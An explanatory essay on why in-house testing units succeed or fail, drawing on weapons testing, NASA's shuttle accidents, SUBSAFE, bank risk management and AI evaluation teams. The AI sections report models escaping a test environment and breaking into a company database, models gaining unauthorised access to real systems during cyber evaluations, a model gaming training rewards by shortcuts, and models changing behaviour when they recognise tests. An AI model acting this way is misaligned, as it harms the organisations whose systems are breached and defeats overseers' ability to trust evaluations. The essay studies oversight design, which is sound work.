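# Why in-house testing and evaluation units succeed or fail inside organisations

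## What an in-house test unit does, and what counts as success

An in-house test unit is a group inside an organisation that tests technology it did not build and reports the results. Armed forces keep such units for weapons, chemical and drug companies for new substances, banks for the mathematical models behind their lending, and, more recently, AI developers for the models they train. The organisation wants a second opinion before it fields, sells or switches on the technology, and it wants that opinion from its own staff, who know the technology and can keep information confidential. A unit can employ excellent testers and still achieve little, since it may never receive the real item or its report may reach the people in charge after the launch.

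The developing team is the people in the same organisation who build the technology and usually want it released. They also test constantly, because nobody can design anything complicated without trying it out. The US Department of Defense calls this developmental testing and distinguishes it from operational testing. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, explains the difference. In developmental testing, contractors and government staff look for feedback on a design before production starts; in operational testing, government staff find out whether the system works in realistic conditions. The statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 10*, defines an operational test more narrowly, as a field test under realistic combat conditions to establish whether a weapon is fit for combat use "by typical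 military users", a group that would not include a manufacturer's test pilot. Congress also barred the official who oversees operational tests from any responsibility for developmental tests, beyond giving advice.

A regulator stands outside the organisation and draws its authority from law. In American banks, in-house validators check the statistical models their colleagues use, while examiners from agencies such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) assess how well the bank manages the risk. In April 2026 the agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will face no supervisory criticism. It also excludes generative AI. A validator who objects to a model now has less regulatory backing and depends more on the authority the bank has given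 the role.

Outside testers work under an agreement that determines what they see. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage, though it made no redactions. An employee would normally see far more but have far less freedom to publish. The distinction between outside and in-house testers is becoming less clear. In November 2026, four outside organisations agreed to work temporarily inside OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the arrangement but found it weaker than the company's original pledge.

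The main kinds of unit check very different things. Weapons test offices judge whether equipment works when troops use it. The best known is the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which dates from 1983. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts to its civilian staff. Company toxicology laboratories expose cells or animals to the firm's own substances to find out what harm they do and at what dose. Unlike the others, quality assurance units check the testing done by such laboratories, not the chemicals themselves. The US rules in eCFR's *§ 792.35 Quality assurance unit* require them to be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people who run each study. Bank model validators re-examine the reasoning and predictions of models that others in the bank built. AI safety evaluation teams run safety evaluations, which are structured tests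 for potentially harmful things a model can do, tends to do, or does when someone pushes it.

AI developers' teams test for several kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists offensive hacking, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, which means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For manipulation, OpenAI is still working out an approach and expects to rely more on monitoring after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also covers user wellbeing, honesty and the model's conduct when it uses tools on its own. Much of the work is red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail or misbehave. Teams test during training, before staff begin to use a model, before public release, and afterwards. OpenAI now requires a safety review at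 each move from research to internal use to release. Early tests matter because a model can do damage before it is released. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* recounts how, in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools.

### One item, six steps

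Before a hypothetical anti-ship missile can be tested in the American system, somebody has to request the test. For major acquisition programmes, Congress has made a standing request by requiring DOT&E to approve the plan for every operational test.

Next, the testers must receive the missiles, launchers and accompanying data. The number of missiles is contentious, because each one costs money and a handful of shots proves little. Under an older text of the statute, OpenJurist's *10 USC 2399*, the Director of DOT&E decides the number for a major programme. Ordinary sailors then fire the missiles at sea, against targets that behave as an enemy would. The Navy's own test force runs the trial, and the Secretary of the Navy has to pass the results promptly to the Director.

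The Director's report goes to the Secretary of Defense and the defence committees of Congress. The Director may also take a concern to the Secretary without any other official's approval. But other people decide whether to order the missile in quantity, fix it first or cut the order.

Follow-up is easy to forget because by then everyone has moved on to the next programme. It includes checking whether a repaired missile passes a second trial and whether crews report faults that the test missed. Sometimes the most useful follow-up is to reread old records. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems.

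With an AI model the steps overlap more. Receipt means access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one moment of its training, and the version that the team tests may differ from the one the company releases. OpenAI's model Astra shows how a test can lead to a decision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 in-house evaluation found such advances in coding and cybersecurity that the company could not rule out that the model had reached its "critical" level. At that level a model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI acted on this finding while the assessment was still preliminary. It paused the activities involving Astra that fell short of its stricter security requirements, and committed to having government agencies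 and independent organisations test the model before deployment.

### Four measures of success

Coverage is the share of the items and risks needing a test that get one. A laboratory can know quite well what it has tested. The Food and Drug Administration's rule, in LegalFix's *§ 58.35*, requires a quality assurance unit to keep a master schedule of every nonclinical study, indexed by the substance under test, with its start date and current status. But the schedule doesn't include studies that should have been done and weren't, so it isn't enough to calculate coverage.

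Anthropic ran into this problem with its filters against biological weapons. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the filters were off for eleven months from May 2025 on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, leaving about 133 million exchanges from some 50,000 people unfiltered. An internal setting had disabled both blocking and logging, so nobody was alerted. The company's risk report of February 2026 had not treated those platforms as a source of risk, according to a Russian account, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). Replaying the traffic through another model produced 1,197 flagged exchanges. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming, and reviewers who read those 62 found no clearly malicious use. The harm was probably small, but the February assessment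 was incomplete, and Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the chemical and biological risk and conceded that other unknown problems of this kind are now more likely.

Validity is how closely a test result matches the item's behaviour in real use. A team can complete every test it planned and still misjudge the item. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* summarises an Anthropic paper of November 2026 with an example: a model that refuses every question about suicide scores well on a test of refusal rates, yet a person in distress may need sympathy and a pointer to human help. A test with a single prompt will also miss cases where a model refuses a bad request at first but gives way after several follow-up questions.

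Two further threats to validity are harder to prevent through test design. The first is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic found its models sometimes did this and changed their behaviour. The company allows that this may happen more often than its researchers can detect. The second is that tests may become too easy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* observes that Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its tests of autonomous work. Anthropic therefore based its judgement of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace junior researchers mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. They may well have been right, but so small a survey is weak evidence for such a large conclusion. OpenAI's framework addresses part of the problem by treating a single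 round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

A test result is timely if it arrives while the decision is still open. Under the older weapons statute, however, if the department goes ahead with operational use early, the Director reports "as soon as practicable after the decision". Programme managers often blame testing for delays, but GAO says testing usually reveals problems that began years earlier, with optimistic assumptions about how the weapon would perform. That seems right as far as it goes, though GAO also concedes that a test at the end shows troops a weapon's limits but does little to get them a better one sooner.

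Uptake is the share of serious findings that change a decision. One finding led to the Astra pause, but an outsider would need the full list of serious findings, including those that managers overruled, to calculate uptake. Even a high uptake can be misleading, because a unit that reports only what its managers will accept has an uptake of 100%.

Organisations are tempted to count reports because that is much easier than judging whether the tests were sound, early enough and useful. The count doesn't measure any of those things, and a unit can double it by testing the easiest item twice or splitting one report in two. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The February edition appeared while the filters were off. In August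 the company raised its estimate of the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, from "very low" to "low", citing hacking incidents involving its own models.

### Two models, as illustrations

The numbers in both models are invented. In the first, a unit's monthly output equals the smallest of its capacities. Suppose that it has staff for 6 tests a month and equipment for 4, and that the developing team releases 2 items to it:

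output = min(6, 4, 2) = 2

Doubling the staff gives min(12, 4, 2), so output is still 2. If the developing team released 4 items, output would double without any increase in salaries, and equipment would then become the limit. The US laboratory rules are similar in that a surplus of one resource does not excuse a shortage of another. The contents list in University of Georgia's *Quality Assurance* has separate subparts for personnel, facilities and equipment.

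The model treats all tests as equal in size and quality. In practice, idle testers can build equipment or examine the two items more thoroughly, so the extra staff would improve validity somewhat even where they didn't increase output. The model also assumes that items arrive steadily, but they tend to arrive in bunches just before a launch.

The second model concerns a single serious fault and the chance that it changes a decision. The unit has to cover the item, detect the fault and report it to the person who decides, and that person has to act:

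0.8 covered × 0.7 detected × 0.8 reported × 0.6 acted on ≈ 0.27

Each of these figures looks respectable, but the unit's work still has no effect on nearly three in four serious faults. (Uptake, which counts only faults that the unit has found, is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48.) Effort may be better spent on getting managers to act than on improving the test. A test that never missed a fault would raise the result to only about 0.38. If managers acted on nine in ten reported faults, the result would rise to 0.40 with the test unchanged.

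The multiplication is exact only if each figure describes the faults that survived the previous step. A firm that measures detection on textbook faults and then applies the same 0.7 to unusual ones will overestimate how many it catches. The model also leaves out deterrence, because a developing team that expects a hard test may take more care, and nobody records the faults this prevents. It also doesn't count faults that people fix informally before any decision about release. The Japanese outlet ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic noticed signs that a model in training was earning its rewards by shortcuts, and discarded three days of training; in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found defects in more than a tenth of those in use. Repairs like these would not change the 0.27, and neither would false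 alarms, even ones that delayed a sound product for months.

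## Independence: whom the unit works for and who pays it

An in-house test unit can never be fully independent, because the same organisation employs the testers and the development team. It can still be independent of the development team, though organisations differ greatly in how far they allow this. A development team that controls the testers' careers or money can influence which faults they look for and which they report, without anyone giving an improper order.

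### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Software engineering has a useful definition of independence. The engineers' association IEEE (2004) distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence in IEEE 1012, its standard for verification and validation. Verification means checking that a product meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. The current edition covers hardware and whole systems as well as software (IEEE, 2025).

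Technical independence means that the testers did not help build the product, that they form their own understanding of the problem it has to solve, and that they use their own tools where they can. Testers without it tend to repeat the developers' mistakes. Suppose a bank's developers build a lending model on data from years when house prices only rose, and the validators test it on the same data. The model will pass, and neither group will expect it to fail when prices fall.

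Managerial independence means the testers choose what to test, how and when, and can send their findings to senior management without the developers' approval. If a project manager makes these choices, the testers may do excellent work but only on parts of the product that nobody is worried about. Financial independence means someone outside the developing team controls the testing budget. Otherwise, a manager whose project overspends can take the money from testing, even though projects in trouble need testing most.

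IEEE treats in-house testing as a weaker form of independent testing, in which the organisation gives up some of each kind of independence. It accepts this where the staff's knowledge of the product is worth more than an outsider's objectivity. *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) is more critical, calling the practice "a recipe for failure" in its title.

However, testers can easily lose access to what the developers know. Developers know which part of a design they rushed and which test they repeated until it passed, and they often mention these things over lunch long before they write them down. A tester in another building may learn of a fault only when it is expensive to fix. Developers also grow guarded with someone whose report could delay their launch. A tester who sits with the team hears more, but may gradually start to share its hopes for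 the product.

An organisation therefore has to decide which ties between the testers and the developing team to remove. Testers lose little information when someone outside that team decides their pay and promotion, but they lose a lot when they are kept out of its meetings.

### NASA before the Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, staff of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and of Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had held a teleconference about the launch. In a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reported that nobody had thought to invite anyone from safety, reliability or quality assurance. It also found that no safety representative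 sat on the team that made key decisions during the countdown. The commissioners had listened to many hours of testimony before they realised that no witness had mentioned the safety staff.

The reporting lines help explain the silence. At Marshall, which was responsible for the boosters, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, most of the safety offices reported to the supervisors in charge of preparing each shuttle for launch. The Chief Engineer in Washington had overall responsibility. One of his 20 staff spent a quarter of the working week on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

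NASA had also let the safety workforce at Marshall and headquarters shrink after it declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, apparently because managers thought routine flights would need less checking. But the number of flights was rising, and so was the number of faults to track.

One of those faults, in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between booster segments, destroyed Challenger. NASA found only one problem with these O-rings on the first nine shuttle flights. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the missions had some erosion of the seals or gas leaking past them. Nobody in the safety organisation analysed the trend. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's reliability director, told the Commission that his staff had the data and that, properly assembled, it "just jumps off the page at you".

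The Commission thought that an effective safety organisation might have prevented the accident. That seems right, but better reporting lines alone might not have been enough. In 1983 the shuttle's managers at the Johnson Space Center stopped requiring the projects below them to report many flight safety problems. Johnson's own director of safety proposed the change and later described it as streamlining. The Commission found the change difficult to understand, and it is hard to blame on pressure from the people who built the boosters.

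NASA also had more independent advisers. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress set up the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, on which NASA employees could hold at most four of the nine seats. The panel looked at the shuttle's landing gear, tyres, brakes, spare parts and management, but the Commission found no indication that the panel had ever examined the details of the booster joint. Its independence was of little use here without closer knowledge of the hardware.

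### From Challenger to Columbia

The Commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's Administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created an office within months. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after the loss of a second shuttle, its head never received that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes for money. Congress's auditors had objected in 1990 that safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee, but NASA did not change the funding. In 1999 a team NASA had appointed again found that the safety organisation was not independent enough.

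By 2003 NASA's shuttle programme was buying safety services from the agency's centres, so the programme's budget determined how much safety work it got, and the safety experts depended on their customer for their jobs. The programme manager's own safety staff was one person. At Johnson Space Center, the head of the shuttle safety division represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at the same time. Before each launch he ran a safety review for headquarters, in which he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

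In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia during its launch. A team of engineers asked for images of the shuttle in orbit, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the damage was dangerous without seeing it. They estimated the damage with a model, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model could properly handle. Safety staff belonged to the groups that discussed the problem, but they were largely silent and did not question the model. Columbia broke up on its way home, and all seven astronauts died.

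The Board attributed this silence to a lack of capability and resources independent of the programme. Money affected the safety staff's ability to speak up as well as their willingness. Without their own analysts, they could either accept the engineers' figures or argue in a committee where, as the Board put it, "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability".

The Board also found that system safety engineers worked apart from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on design. NASA's safety staff therefore had the disadvantages of both closeness and distance, because they relied on the programme for their funds but had little part in its technical work.

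To fix this, the Board proposed an independent technical engineering authority that headquarters would fund directly and that would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Board member Stephen Turcotte in a report by the aviation journalist Graham Warwick. The authority would own the technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only it could grant waivers, or permissions to fly despite an unmet requirement. Of the shuttle's 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and its crew, 3,233 had waivers. More than a third of these waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years.

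The proposed authority would consist of engineers doing engineering work, so it wouldn't be as remote as the advisory panel, and its money wouldn't come from the programme's budget. The Challenger and Columbia accidents make a good case for it, but they don't prove that depending on the programme for money caused either one. NASA flew more than 80 missions safely between the two with much the same funding arrangements. Investigators who start from an accident will also find organisational weaknesses that they might have found just as easily in a programme that had no accident.

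### SUBSAFE and its record

The Board presented the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, as a better model. The Navy began it after the submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress what the Navy thinks happened. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last overhaul, the shipyard checked 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that the checks would not delay the boat. Fourteen per cent were substandard, yet Thresher went to sea. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints may have been weak, and the Navy believes that at least one failed and flooded the engine room.

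SUBSAFE divides authority among three groups at the Navy's engineering headquarters. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule. A separate technical authority sets the safety requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions, so a programme manager who is running late cannot relax a requirement to save time. A safety and quality assurance office audits the work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged the Navy's programme to be relatively immune to budget pressure.

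The Navy bases certification on "objective quality evidence", its term for signed records of the materials, welds, inspections and tests, which it keeps for the life of the submarine. If the records for a piece of work are missing, the Navy will not certify it, even if the work was done well. The people who want to sail must therefore prove that the submarine is safe, whereas the engineers who worried about Columbia had to prove that the shuttle was in danger. The requirement also helps a junior inspector, who can point to a missing record instead of having to win an argument about engineering judgement with a senior officer.

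Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. From then until Sullivan testified in October 2003 it lost one, the Scorpion, in 1968. It had never lost a boat with SUBSAFE certification. Scorpion was not certified, though according to Sullivan the evidence suggests that the programme would not have saved her.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the comparison. At the old rate, the Navy would have expected about 13.3 losses in those 40 years. If losses occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of one or none is:

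e^(−13.3) × (1 + 13.3) ≈ 0.00002

Luck can be ruled out on those assumptions, but the old rate is an average over almost half a century of submarines, from the small boats of the First World War to the nuclear-powered Thresher. If better boats and crews had already cut losses to one every ten years by 1963, the Navy would have expected four losses, and the chance of one or none rises to about 9 per cent. SUBSAFE probably did make submarines safer, but this is less certain than the raw figures suggest.

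It is even harder to say how much of the improvement came from independence, because the Navy introduced new design requirements, control of materials, inspections and audits together. It now also plays recordings of a collapsing hull in annual training. The Navy gave SUBSAFE a narrow task, to keep water out and bring the boat back up if water gets in, which makes clear requirements easier to write.

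The loss record also cannot show what a separate safety and quality assurance office added. Audits began in 1963, but the Navy set up the office as an independent organisation only in September 1985, and it lost no certified submarine in the 22 years before that or the 18 years after. The office's early audits are better evidence. Its auditors and a panel of senior reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat firm standards as goals, problems the existing organisation had evidently let develop.

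The Columbia board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently verifies Air Force launches and reviews each rocket from design to flight. The board gave a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for these rockets, against 14.6 per cent for commercial ones, and credited the corporation's work with significantly reducing engineering errors. The figures came from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum, so the source had an interest in them. The two groups of rockets may also have differed in age, design and how much their owners spent on them.

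### Risk managers in banks

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) compares the risk management functions of about 70 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. A risk management function monitors a bank's overall exposure to losses. This work is broader than testing, but its staff have a similar problem, because they have to restrain colleagues who bring in the bank's revenue.

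The researchers built an index of how strong and independent this function was at each bank. The index included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. A risk officer who earns a small fraction of the chief executive's pay probably finds it harder to stop a profitable trade.

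Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and better operating and stock market results. They also had lower tail risk, measured by the average return on a bank's shares on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Across the whole period, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

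The main difficulty is working out what causes what. A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer could have little effect of their own. The researchers used the previous year's score and allowed for lasting differences between banks. These steps account for banks that have always been cautious, but they work less well when a board becomes cautious and then changes both its staff and its lending. Banks may also strengthen risk management because they see trouble coming, which could hide a real benefit.

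The index also mixes independence with seniority, pay and expertise, so a bank cannot use it to decide whether to move its risk staff out of the business or just pay them more. It is still better evidence than a handful of accidents, because it includes banks that did well as well as those that did badly.

### AI evaluation teams

In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also describes the replacement as an executive in charge of both research and safety teams. The arrangement resembles the one at Marshall, where the head of reliability answered to the person responsible for developing the hardware. If an evaluation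 threatens to delay a model, the executive in charge of both must weigh the delay against the research teams' plans.

The merger has some advantages. Safety staff who work alongside researchers may hear about a new training method before the company uses it on a large model, and may find it easier to get a fault fixed. An executive responsible for both groups also can't dismiss safety as another department's concern. But these advantages come mainly from daily contact, which the company could have kept while leaving the safety staff's appraisals and promotions to someone else.

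Accounts differ on how much of the older structure survives. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both could be partly right if the same people still run the tests but now report to different managers. That would preserve their expertise but change their independence, so a team with the old name would not show that the older structure survives.

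The Safety Advisory Group sits above the testers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes it as an internal group of leaders from different parts of the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and advises on release. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice. The group's members belong to the same management that wants to release models, though they may well be excellent judges of risk.

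The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these decisions for the board, has more distance. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers, joined both the committee and the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. The committee can refuse a release, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli*. It will help the evaluators more if they can reach it without going through the executives whose decision they question, as the Pentagon's test director can reach the Secretary of Defense. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes another route to the board, through auditors independent of senior management.

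OpenAI can change much of this structure by itself. Its *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and the company expects to keep revising it. NASA was similarly free to change its own structure in the early 1960s, when its human space flight programme funded a reliability and quality office. By 1963 the office had disappeared from the organisation chart.

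Technical independence may be the easiest kind for an AI developer to improve. People who did not train a model can write their own tests for it and keep the questions secret from the people who did. Surveying colleagues is a poor substitute. The respondents to Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 knew the model well, but they worked for the company that was about to sell it. An outside check on some of their answers would have shown whether this affected them.

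Much less is public about how evaluators are funded and paid. OpenAI's account of who reviews a report and who approves a release does not cover who sets the evaluators' budget, who decides their pay and promotion, or whether a project can take back their funds when it runs late. Control of computing time needs the same scrutiny as control of the budget, because evaluators cannot run large tests without it. If the executive who runs research also allocates computing time, the evaluators will have to compete for it with the next training run. Shares are a further problem because evaluators who hold them gain from a successful launch, no matter who appraises their work.

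## Custody: whether testers get the real item and what they may do with it

Even a unit with no ties to the developing team can test only what it is given. Custody means who holds the item under test and its data, and what the holder may do with them. Poor custody can mislead people without anyone lying, because testers may accurately describe what they examined while readers assume they examined something else.

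### Five questions about custody

When a company's test unit receives a new motorcycle helmet, the testers should first ask whether it is the real item. A helmet that a designer moulded by hand may be thicker than the ones from the factory, so a good result may not hold for the helmets customers buy. The testers should also ask whether the design is final. If the factory later switches to a cheaper lining, the helmet they tested will differ from the ones sold.

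How long testers may keep an item determines which faults they can find. An afternoon is enough to discover that a helmet's strap snaps, but its shell may take two summers of sunlight to become brittle. A short loan also leaves no time to repeat a surprising result, so the testers may never learn whether they found a fault or made a mistake.

Testers who may not alter or destroy a helmet can measure its shell and estimate how it would take a blow, but they can't hit it to check the estimate. Owners sometimes lend an item on terms that rule out the most informative test, as the US Navy did between the world wars when it lent a ship as a torpedo target.

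Who holds the records also matters. If the developing team keeps earlier results to itself, the unit won't know that a helmet design passed only on its sixth attempt. If nobody recorded which batch the tested helmet came from, the test will be of little help when a rider's helmet cracks a year later.

### Batches and samples in drug research

Simple mishaps can lead a laboratory to test the wrong substance without realising it. A technician may take the wrong drum from a shelf, or a chemical may break down in a warm storeroom. The US rules on good laboratory practice, Part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, are meant to prevent this. They cover laboratory and animal studies that support applications to research or market products such as drugs. The eCFR still listed them in June 2026.

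The laboratory has to establish the identity, strength, purity and stability of each batch of the test substance. *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2002) requires separate areas, where necessary to prevent contamination and mix-ups, for storing the substance, mixing it with a carrier such as animal feed, and storing the mixture. The laboratory must also analyse the mixture to check that it is uniform and at the right concentration, as FDA noted when it amended the rules in 1987. If a powder settles at the bottom of the feed bin, the rats fed from the top get a small dose and the rest get a large one, so the reported dose is wrong for both groups.

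Section 58.107, which the University of Georgia lists under "Test and Control Articles", requires the laboratory to record the date and quantity each time it receives or distributes a batch. For studies longer than four weeks, the laboratory must also keep reserve samples. If rats in a study develop liver tumours and the manufacturer blames a contaminated batch, the distribution records show which batch those rats ate, and a chemist can test the reserve sample for the contaminant.

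These requirements cost money, and FDA has dropped some of them where they seemed excessive. Since the 1987 amendment, laboratories have not had to characterise the ordinary feed and water they give to comparison animals, or keep samples of them. The rules also can't ensure that a batch is representative, because a company may test a pure, stable, well-labelled batch and later change how it manufactures the drug. Good records make it possible to discover the difference if someone checks them.

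### The Zero from Akutan Island

In June 1942 a Japanese pilot crashed his Zero fighter in a bog on Akutan Island in the Aleutians. An American crew reached the wreck on 12 July, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Captured Zero Fighters Yielded Intelligence for Allies*, and the Navy recovered it on the third attempt. The Navy then shipped the aircraft 2,800 miles to San Diego, according to Invention & Technology's *Koga's Zero*.

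This was a real Zero, but it had landed upside down. The journalist Elizabeth Hanes writes that Navy mechanics salvaged what they could and made the few new parts they needed. Lieutenant Commander Eddie Sanders studied the aircraft for a week while they finished the repairs. He then made 24 flights between 20 September and 15 October 1942, according to his log, as quoted in CAF Utah Wing's *Koga's Zero*.

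In those few weeks, Sanders and other test pilots found serious weaknesses. The Zero was famous for its agility, but at high speed it lost much of it and had difficulty rolling to the right. An American pilot with a Zero behind him could therefore dive to gain speed and roll right.

The Navy could not learn everything from one repaired aircraft. Its trouble rolling right might have come from the design or from the crash, and the United States had no other flyable Zero for comparison. The Navy also couldn't sensibly shoot at its only example to see how much damage a Zero could take. But it didn't have to give the aircraft back, so it could later test anything Sanders had missed.

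### The MiG-21 on loan

In 1968 the United States borrowed a Soviet-built MiG-21, a type that American pilots were then fighting over Vietnam. The loan lasted about eleven weeks, from 23 January to 8 April (Aviation Archives, *The U. S. Air Force “Have Doughnut” Project*, 2018). The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division tested the aircraft, under the code name HAVE DOUGHNUT, at Groom Lake in Nevada, better known as Area 51. Declassified documents collected by Richelson (2013) show that the site held several secretly obtained Soviet fighters during the Cold War.

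The official account, Foreign Technology Division's *Have Doughnut* (1969), shows how quickly a loan runs out. The team flew on 39 days from 8 February to 30 March. It planned 134 flights but lost 21 to bad weather and 11 to maintenance, leaving 102. Most flights lasted well under an hour. The team flew the MiG in mock battles against American aircraft on 46 flights and used the rest for measurements and technical intelligence.

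Because the MiG might break down for good at any time, the team treated each flight as possibly the last. The team's top priority was to fly it against the F-4 and the F-105 at the low and medium altitudes where air battles over Vietnam took place. Precise performance measurements ranked second and mock battles with other aircraft third, though the flights did not strictly follow that order. There were no spare parts, so ground crews towed the MiG to and from the runway to save its brakes and tyres.

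The aircraft was in good condition, with only 135 hours on the airframe according to Air Force Flight Test Center's *January 23, 1968*. But the group of models it belonged to made up only 417 of the 1,793 MiG-21s that the Foreign Technology Division counted in the world's air forces, excluding Soviet units stationed in Eastern Europe. Findings about the airframe probably applied to the other models too, but findings about the radar or gunsight might not have.

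The lender also withheld the Soviet ATOLL missiles, according to a former member of the Groom Lake team in Roadrunners Internationale's *Exploitation of Soviet MiGs at Area 51*. The testers made two wooden pylons and hung American training missiles from them. The training missiles had the same drag as ATOLLs, so pilots could measure how the load affected the MiG's flight, but nobody could learn how well an ATOLL found its target. In tests of the F-105's radar warning receiver, the receiver detected the MiG's radar at about 3.5 kilometres on average. The testers warned that this could already be inside an ATOLL's range, but they had no ATOLL to check this with.

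The testers could alter the aircraft a little. They replaced its radio and some instruments and added cameras and recorders. They also changed it, perhaps unintentionally, by using an American fuel, JP-5, whereas countries that flew the MiG used something closer to JP-1. The engine left almost no smoke on the first four flights, but after the fifth its trail grew steadily more visible and carbon built up inside. The Navy's part of the account describes this in detail, but the Air Force's Tactical Air Command still listed the absence of smoke among the aircraft's good features. Pilots looking for MiGs over Vietnam needed to know how visible the aircraft was when it arrived in January, before the testers ran their own fuel through it.

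Limits on time and ammunition weakened some conclusions. The Navy called the MiG's cannon "100 percent reliable" after five bursts of ten rounds, all in gentle flight at targets on the ground. If j is the chance that a burst jams the gun, and bursts are independent, the chance of five clean bursts is (1 − j)^5. This falls to 5 per cent when:

j = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the test therefore ruled out only jam rates above about 45 per cent of bursts. To rule out rates above 5 per cent, the Navy would have needed 59 bursts without a jam, or 590 rounds. Even then, it would have learned little about how the gun fires in a hard turn.

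The team also had to return the aircraft intact. The Navy inferred that hits on more than 85 per cent of the airframe would probably destroy the aircraft, because its engine was unprotected and its fuel tanks were not self-sealing. It also judged from the design that a pilot could eject safely at high speed. Both judgements were reasonable, but testing them properly would have meant shooting at the airframe and firing the ejection seat. The team had only one MiG, so it couldn't try tactics against two or more. The Navy also did not check acceleration above 1.2 times the speed of sound.

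The team still learned a good deal. Below 15,000 feet, the MiG shook so badly above about 595 knots that the pilot could not use it as a weapon. He also could not see into a 50-degree cone behind him, and his gunsight was useless in turns above three times the force of gravity. An American pilot could therefore escape a MiG by flying low and fast, or attack it from the blind cone.

Most of the results agreed with existing intelligence estimates, but the flights also showed that some estimates were wrong, and nobody could have known beforehand which ones. Technical data had suggested that the MiG would beat the F-4 in a zoom, a steep climb that trades speed for height. In flight the F-4 won at subsonic speeds, up to 35,000 feet. When it had to hold its speed, the MiG also turned slightly less tightly than the charts predicted.

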